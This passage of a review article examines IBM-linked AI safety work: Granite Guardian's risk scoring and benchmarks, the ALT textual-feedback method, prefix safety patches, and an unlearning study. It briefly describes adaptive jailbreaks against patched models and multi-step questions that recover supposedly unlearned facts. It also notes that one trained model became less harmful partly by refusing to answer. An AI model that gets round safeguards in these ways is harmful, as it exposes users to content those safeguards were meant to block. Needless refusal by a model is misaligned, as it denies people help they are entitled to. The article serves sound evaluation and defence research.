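For the harm categories, the team took 7,000 prompts from a public Anthropic dataset, had three language models respond to them, and asked three people to label each prompt-response pair independently. They then sent the annotators 1,000 pairs for which an early version of Guardian had given uncertain predictions, and later about 2,000 synthetic pairs. The synthetic data includes harmless prompts that look harmful, such as "How do I smash a ball in tennis?", to reduce false alarms. For groundedness, a language model wrote plausible wrong answers to questions about a document. In one case, the document describes the singer Peggy Seeger as an American who lived in Britain for more than 30 years, and the wrong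 answer is that she is British.

To run a check, a developer fills in a template containing the text, the definition of one risk, and instructions for the model to act as a safety agent. The model must answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the text is harmful by that definition.

The risk score comes from the probabilities the model gives to its first token, which is a word or piece of a word. Let $U$ be the tokens containing "yes" among the 20 most probable ones, in any mixture of capitals and spaces, and let $S$ be those containing "no". Then

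$$\text{risk} = \frac{\sum_{u \in U} P(u)}{\sum_{u \in U} P(u) + \sum_{s \in S} P(s)}$$

Suppose, in a made-up example, that "Yes" has a probability of 0.50, "yes" 0.10 and "YES" 0.05, for a total of 0.65, and that the variants of "No" total 0.30. The remaining 0.05 belongs to other tokens and is ignored. The risk score is 0.65/(0.65 + 0.30), or about 0.68. Whoever deploys the model chooses how high the score must be before the system blocks or flags the text.

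### How well it did

On the combined harm tests, the 8B model had an AUC of 0.871, compared with 0.841 for the best of Meta's Llama Guard models. On groundedness it averaged 0.854, behind 0.873 for MiniCheck, a specialised model of similar size. The 2B model was much weaker. It scored 0.782 on harm, below the 0.796 of a Llama Guard model half its size, and 0.800 on groundedness, below the 0.822 that IBM's smaller 2024 detector scored on the same nine datasets.

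Granite Guardian's lead on harm may partly reflect how the models were tested. Google's ShieldGemma models came far behind, with AUCs of 0.748 to 0.772, but Padhi and colleagues gave them only one policy, "Dangerous Content", while the tests also covered hate, sexual content and other harms. The choice of test data may also have helped Guardian. Of the eight test sets for which the paper gives separate AUCs, the 8B model came first only on the three whose prompts come at least partly from the Anthropic data that IBM also used for training. A Llama Guard model did better on each of the other five. This pattern is a reason to test the models on other data, though it doesn't prove that familiarity explains the lead.

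AUC is also a poor guide to how a guardrail would behave in use, where harmful prompts may be rare. If a developer accepts false alarms on 10% of harmless texts, the 8B model catches 68% of harmful ones. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 prompts were harmful, the model would catch 68 of them and wrongly flag 990 of the other 9,900. The table shows the same calculation for the two stricter settings the team tested.

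| False-alarm rate | Harmful prompts caught (of 100) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 9,900) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68 | 990 | 6% |
| 1% | 29 | 99 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 7 | 10 | 42% |

At the 1% setting, Llama Guard 3 8B would catch 32 harmful prompts. At the 10% setting, a company that refused every flagged prompt would turn away about 15 harmless prompts for each harmful one it stopped. Ordinary prompts may cause fewer false alarms, because the benchmarks contain many deliberately difficult texts. The detectors paper argues that missing harmful text is worse for a user than a false alarm. When harm is rare, acting on that preference means refusing many harmless prompts, unless a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

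IBM trained and tested Guardian only in English. The 18 annotators whose details the paper lists all lived in the United States, eight of them in Florida. They agreed fairly well, with agreement scores from 0.67 to 0.89, but these scores don't show whether people elsewhere would agree with them. Such a narrow group fits badly with Guardian's definition of general harm as "content considered universally harmful". The models also don't fully take context into account, as the paper acknowledges. In *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, written for Mozilla.ai, Pakzad (2026) argues that guardrails need testing for particular languages and contexts.

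### Later versions and outside tests

The newest version is Granite Guardian 4.1, from April 2026. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* describes it as a direct replacement for version 3.3, with more risk definitions. IBM Research's later announcement, *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents*, covers new language and speech models but no new Guardian.

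The update scored lower than version 3.3 on safety tests, with F1 falling from 0.81 to 0.79, according to the model's page on Ollama, a platform for running open models. F1 combines the share of harmful texts a model catches with the share of its flags that are right. The update was better at spotting faulty requests that an AI agent makes to other software, with accuracy rising from 0.74 to 0.79.

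The best outside evidence for Granite Guardian predates version 4.1. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that in 2025 Guardian models held six of the top ten places, including the first three, on GuardBench, a benchmark from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. IBM's documentation reports that, as of October 2025, Guardian had stayed in the top three of LLM-AggreFact, a public leaderboard for groundedness.

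Murugesan is credited on the original paper, but he is not one of the five authors the preprint marks as equal contributors. It isn't clear whether he worked on the later versions. IBM's announcement of version 4.1 names no one who worked on Guardian, and Ollama lists the developer only as IBM Research.

### Can a custom definition replace a written policy?

The template has a slot for the definition, so developers can write their own. An example in IBM's documentation defines the risk as any user message containing personal information. When the user gives a Social Security number, the model outputs "yes". This rule is cruder than the one in *Protecting Users From Themselves*, which allows whatever details the task requires. A payroll assistant may need the number, so its developer would have to write that exception into the definition.

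A definition like this can work for a rule that can be checked by reading the conversation, such as a bank's ban on naming certain rival products, if the definition lists those products. It works less well for a rule that depends on outside facts, such as IBM's ban on working for a competitor. Covering many rules is also difficult. IBM's conduct guidelines contain 306 policies, so giving each its own definition would mean up to 306 checks on every message. Combining them would require the model to judge many conditions at once.

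Version 3.3 was bad at that. On a test of whether responses met several instructions at once, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on responses that complied and on those that didn't, was 0.458, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Version 4.1 reached 0.844. But the test builds on IFEval, whose instructions mostly concern form, such as length or required words, and conduct rules require more interpretation. On a second test, InfoBench, version 4.1's two scores were 0.706 and 0.726. IBM warns that custom definitions "require testing", and to test them a company would need examples of its own rules, like those that Alignment Studio's Auditors use.

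Even a very accurate detector meets only some of a written policy's requirements. In the Alignment Studio demonstration, a guardrail could have blocked a bad answer to the employee's question about insider information, but the employee would still have needed a useful answer.

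## Changing a model's behaviour: textual feedback and safety patches

Murugesan co-wrote papers on two ways to change the model policy (the model's output probabilities), which a guardrail leaves unchanged. The first trains the whole model on outputs labelled in words. The second trains only a short prefix that goes in front of every input.

### How alignment with textual feedback works

A common way to train a model on feedback is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, a reward model gives each one a number, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely in small, limited steps. Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, argued that a single number conveys too little about what people want. The group, from ETH Zürich and IBM, proposed using words instead and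 called the method ALT. It has four steps:

1. The model writes several outputs for each prompt.
2. A reward model or another language model supplies a label for each output, such as "nontoxic" or "very toxic".
3. The developers put the label in front of the prompt and train the model to produce the output that received it. Bad outputs are useful too, because they teach the model what "very toxic" means.
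4. The developers put the best label in front of each prompt, collect and label new outputs, and train again.

After the last round, the best label stays in front of every prompt. For prompt $x$, output $y$ and label $f$, training reduces the average over the collected examples of

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x,f) \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y \mid x,f)\big) \;-\; \alpha\,H\big(p_\theta(y \mid x,f)\big)$$

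Here $p_\theta$ is the model being trained and $p_0$ is the initial model. The first term falls as the output becomes more likely given its label. The second term grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of $p_0$, so it discourages drift. $H$ is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many outputs, so subtracting it encourages variety. The constants $\beta$ and $\alpha$ weight the last two terms. In the toxicity experiment, the drift term kept the model from avoiding toxicity by writing gibberish. The team dropped it for the other two tasks.

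### What the labels achieved

For the toxicity test, the team trained GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. Perspective API, a Google service, scored the toxicity of the model's outputs from 0 to 1, and the team sorted the outputs into five groups labelled from "nontoxic" to "very toxic". The trained model wrote 25 continuations of each test prompt. The table shows the average score of the most toxic continuation and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

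| Training | Average worst score | Prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.527 | 52.0% |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% |
| Quark, as first published | 0.196 | 3.5% |
| Quark, scored again | 0.148 | 1.8% |
| ALT | 0.082 | 0.4% |

ALT's score is 62% lower than PPO's, but the comparison is not quite fair because the team took PPO's score from earlier work and Google changes Perspective over time. When the team rescored an existing Quark model with the newer version, its score fell from 0.196 to 0.148, so PPO's might have fallen too. Comparing ALT's 0.082 with Quark's 0.148 is better, because Quark works in much the same way but marks each group with a new symbol instead of a word.

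On summaries of Reddit posts, ALT performed about as well as PPO. The team turned a reward model's scores into five labels, from "Horrible" to "Excellent". GPT-4 preferred ALT's summaries to PPO's exactly half the time, while Quark's won only 36% of their comparisons with PPO's. ALT used about 19,000 training prompts, compared with 116,000 for PPO, but it didn't necessarily need less computing, since the team generated 96 summaries for each prompt, about 1.8 million in all, and trained on ten of each 96. ALT's summaries were also shorter, averaging 46 tokens to PPO's 68.

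For dialogue, GPT-3.5 gave each response one of four labels, from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful". Over 20 rounds of training, responses with the best label rose by 49% and harmful ones fell by 50%. The team also trained a model on the same judgements written as numbers, such as "harmful:0,helpful:2". That model became less harmful partly by becoming less helpful, for example by refusing to answer.

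These labels combine two aims in one phrase, whereas Alignment Studio's Instructors component would weight a separate reward for each aim. The labels' quality depends on GPT-3.5's judgement, and some of the resulting answers were poor. When a user asked what to put in a sister's shampoo bottle as a prank, the ALT model expressed sympathy for the "difficult situation" and suggested nothing.

### Are words a richer signal than numbers?

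ALT's successes don't show that textual feedback carries more information than numerical feedback. In the toxicity and summary experiments, the team made the labels from scores, so "nontoxic" carried less information than the score behind it. In the dialogue experiment, the words and the numbers carried the same information. The advantage of words probably came from what the model had already learned about their meaning. A pretrained model has learned something about what "excellent" implies, but it still has to learn what a new symbol stands for.

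The team's one test of richer feedback did not improve the summaries. GPT-3.5 wrote a comment of up to ten words on the accuracy, coverage and coherence of each Reddit summary. After six rounds, the trained model's summaries had an average reward-model score of 2.82, compared with 2.89 for the model before this training and 3.58 for ALT with five fixed labels. GPT-4's evaluation showed no real difference between the first two, so the comments seem to have neither helped nor harmed. Abadal Lloret and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's feedback was too inconsistent, because its comments on the same summary were sometimes contradictory.

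The method itself may also be at fault. One comment was "Lacks coverage of trip details and wife's perspective". ALT trains the model to write a summary with those gaps whenever it sees that comment, whereas a person would use the comment to improve the summary. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) makes the related criticism that methods which train a model to produce outputs matching given feedback treat the feedback as a goal and don't use it to work out which parts of a failed output were wrong.

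Later work suggests that free-form comments can succeed, although they failed in ALT. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a recipe close to ALT's with a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, and comments from GPT-5-nano. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 38.7%. This was about the same as the 38.4% reached by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trained on numerical scores from the same judge. Mathematics problems have correct answers, however, so it's easier to comment on them consistently than on summaries.

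Accuracy depended on the quality of the comments, falling by 2.5 points when casual comments, like those of ordinary users, replaced reviewer-style ones. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) include ALT in their survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, and call feedback quality the key factor in performance. They also warn that a model trained to follow critiques may follow wrong ones, and note that no theory yet predicts when verbal feedback will help.

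Developers can combine scores with written comments. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), a judge gives each draft both, and the model uses the comment to write a second version. Training then teaches the model to produce the improvement without seeing a comment.

### How a safety patch works

ALT changes the whole model, which takes a lot of resources to repeat whenever someone finds a fault. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and IBM proposed a repair that needs fewer resources, for use between major releases. They assumed that a safer model already exists but that customers can't easily switch to it, perhaps because it is too large to send to their devices or is available only through its provider's interface.

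A language model converts each token of its input into a vector. A safety policy patch is a set of 50 extra vectors placed in front of these. Because the extra vectors don't have to match real words, training can adjust them freely while the model's own parameters stay fixed. In Llama-2-7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the patch has 204,800 parameters, or about 0.003% of the model's total. The patch file is 4.7 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for the model.

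Training has two stages. In the first, the safer model answers a set of prompts, and the patch is trained to make the flawed model reproduce those answers token by token. The second uses direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Padhi and colleagues applied to IBM's conduct guidelines. It trains on pairs of answers, with the better answer coming from the safer model and the worse one from the flawed model. Only the patch is adjusted, to make the flawed model more likely to give the better answer and less likely to give the worse one. Both stages were needed, because after imitation alone the patched model was no better than chance at ranking safe answers above unsafe ones, and DPO alone reduced toxicity but damaged the writing.

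Two filters remove uninformative pairs before the second stage. In the toxicity experiment, the two answers' toxicity scores had to differ by more than 0.3, and the better answer had to score no more than 0.5. For example, hypothetical answers scoring 0.45 and 0.30 are too similar to teach much. Answers scoring 0.95 and 0.60 differ enough, but the better one is still toxic, so training on it would reward toxic text.

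### What the patches did

The table compares each patch with a short written instruction, such as "Generate safe responses", and with the safer model it imitated. The toxicity rows show the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 outputs was toxic. The gender rows show the share of generated sentences containing words such as "he" or "she". The last three rows show the share of 320 harmful requests that received an unsafe answer.

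| Test and model | No patch | Instruction | Patch | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Toxicity, Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxicity, Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Gender, Llama-2-7B | 29% | 28% | 1% | 0% |
| Gender, Vicuna-7B | 31% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Gender, Vicuna-13B | 33% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, Gemma2-9B | 68.0% | 40.3% | 0% | 0% |
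| Harmful requests, Mistral-7B | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, Llama-3-8B | 68.0% | 28.1% | 0% | 0% |

The toxicity results are the most convincing, partly because the patches also worked on a second set of prompts that the group hadn't used for training. Patched Llama-2 was less toxic than the safer model it copied, probably because the group used the least toxic of that model's 25 outputs as the better answer in each pair.

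The gender results are weaker than they look, because the measure treats every gendered word as bias and a model can get a perfect score by saying nothing specific about anyone. Asked to continue one sentence about a friend who likes the colour grey and another about a friend who likes collecting, patched Vicuna-7B began both continuations with the same description of someone "very social and outgoing". Patched Vicuna-13B stopped writing gendered words but kept most of its underlying preference. On a second measure, which compares the probabilities a model gives to male and female words and where 0 means no preference, the patch moved it only from 0.45 to 0.43, while the safer model scored 0.14.

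The perfect scores on harmful requests should also be read with some caution. The group had made the flawed models unusually compliant by fine-tuning them on ordinary instructions. It used Llama Guard 3, a competitor of Granite Guardian, both to select the training pairs and to judge the results. The group reports no test on harmless requests, and a patch that made a model refuse everything would also have scored 0%.

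The same patches reduced the success rate of three kinds of jailbreak from 100% to 0%. One was adaptive, meaning it revised its prompts in response to the model's replies, but it had only five attempts at each request. Arif and colleagues list stronger adaptive attacks as an open question. They also acknowledge that the method depends on having a reasonably safe model to copy.

### What a patch costs

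The usual lightweight alternative is LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices inside the model's layers. The group trained both methods on the same data to reduce toxicity in Llama-2.

| Method | Trainable parameters | Toxicity reduction | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40 million | 73% | 24% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 69% | 22.5% |
| Patch | 0.2 million | 69% | 2.5% |

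A patched model is slightly less safe than one trained with LoRA, but the patch is a much smaller file. Its speed advantage is less certain, because developers can usually merge LoRA's matrices into the model's parameters, which removes the delay they add. A patch is also easier to withdraw, since the customer only has to delete the prefix.

The toxicity patches had little effect on the two Llama models' scores on MMLU, a test of general ability across 57 subjects. Llama-2's score fell from 45.7% to 45.1% and Llama-3's from 66.0% to 65.9%. Aya-23's fell further, from 49.4% to 44.0%, and in a separate breakdown its score on computer security fell from 66% to 52%. A company would have to run this check for each model it patches.

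Combining patches worked badly. The paper's conclusion states that simply joining patches end to end combines their effects, but its experiments on Llama-2 don't support this.

| Patches | Prompts with a toxic output | Sentences with gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 66% |
| Toxicity only | 43% | 70% |
| Average of the toxicity and gender patches | 100% | 60% |
| Gender patch trained and added after the toxicity patch | 83% | 15% |
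| One patch trained on toxicity, then on gender | 58% | 3% |

The last two rows include some toxicity examples in the gender training to reduce forgetting, but much of the first repair was still lost. With harmful requests added as a third risk, the toxic share rose to 85% for a single patch and 93% for joined patches. The toxicity patch also starts at 43% here, compared with 12.5% in the earlier test on the same model with the same number of outputs per prompt. Software vendors can release one patch after another, but these results suggest that a model's vendor would have to retrain and retest the whole set for each new patch.

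### A patch copies behaviour, not a rule

The patch learns from the safer model's answers, filtered by a toxicity score or a similar measure. The only written policy used in training is the short instruction that supplies the patch's starting values, although the method has "policy" in its name. The safer model can come from a different family. When the group patched Llama-2 using answers from Aya-23, 8.3% of prompts led to a toxic output, compared with 18.3% when the answers came from a safer version of Llama-2.

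To patch a model to follow IBM's conduct guidelines, developers would need another model that already follows them, perhaps one trained with Alignment Studio. If that model misapplied the rule on gifts, the patch would copy the mistake. Critics would have to find it by testing the patched model's answers against the guidelines, because the patch is a set of 50 vectors that can't be read like sentences.

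### Does a model forget what developers remove?

A patch doesn't remove any information from a model, and anyone who deletes the prefix gets the original model back. Unlearning is a more ambitious approach, in which developers try to remove particular information from a trained model, for example because a person has a legal right to have it erased. Murugesan is the third of five authors on a paper that tests whether this works.

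In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026) first prompt a model for facts about a subject, such as Stephen King, and turn its answers into a knowledge graph. They use the graph to write questions that take one, two or three linked facts to answer. For example, a one-step question is "Who wrote *The Shining*?" and a two-step question is "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" They then apply an unlearning method and ask the model the questions again.

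| Llama 3.1 8B | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.6% | 97.2% | 84.1% |
| After unlearning, average of 12 methods | 20.1% | 27.0% | 33.9% |
| After the best method overall | 11.2% | 18.7% | 28.1% |

Indirect questions normally make a model less accurate, but after unlearning they recovered more of the facts it was meant to forget than direct questions did. A developer who tested only direct questions would overestimate how much the model had forgotten. Unlearning also damaged knowledge the model should have kept. Accuracy on facts one link away from the target fell from 98.9% to an average of 61.7%.

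Shah and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the model. It mostly identified the answers to direct questions in its middle layers, but for two-step questions it identified the book in the early layers and the author later. They suggest, as a possible explanation, that unlearning may disrupt the direct route and leave the indirect one open. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* supports the main finding, as it also warns that facts can survive through related knowledge.

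The test works best for famous subjects, because it relies on the model to output the information it holds. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to apply to specialist knowledge, such as details of cyberattacks, where failed unlearning could be more dangerous. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even when unlearning succeeds, information can remain in the documents a system retrieves, in its caches and in an agent's memory. A company that has to erase a customer's data would need to clear those as well.
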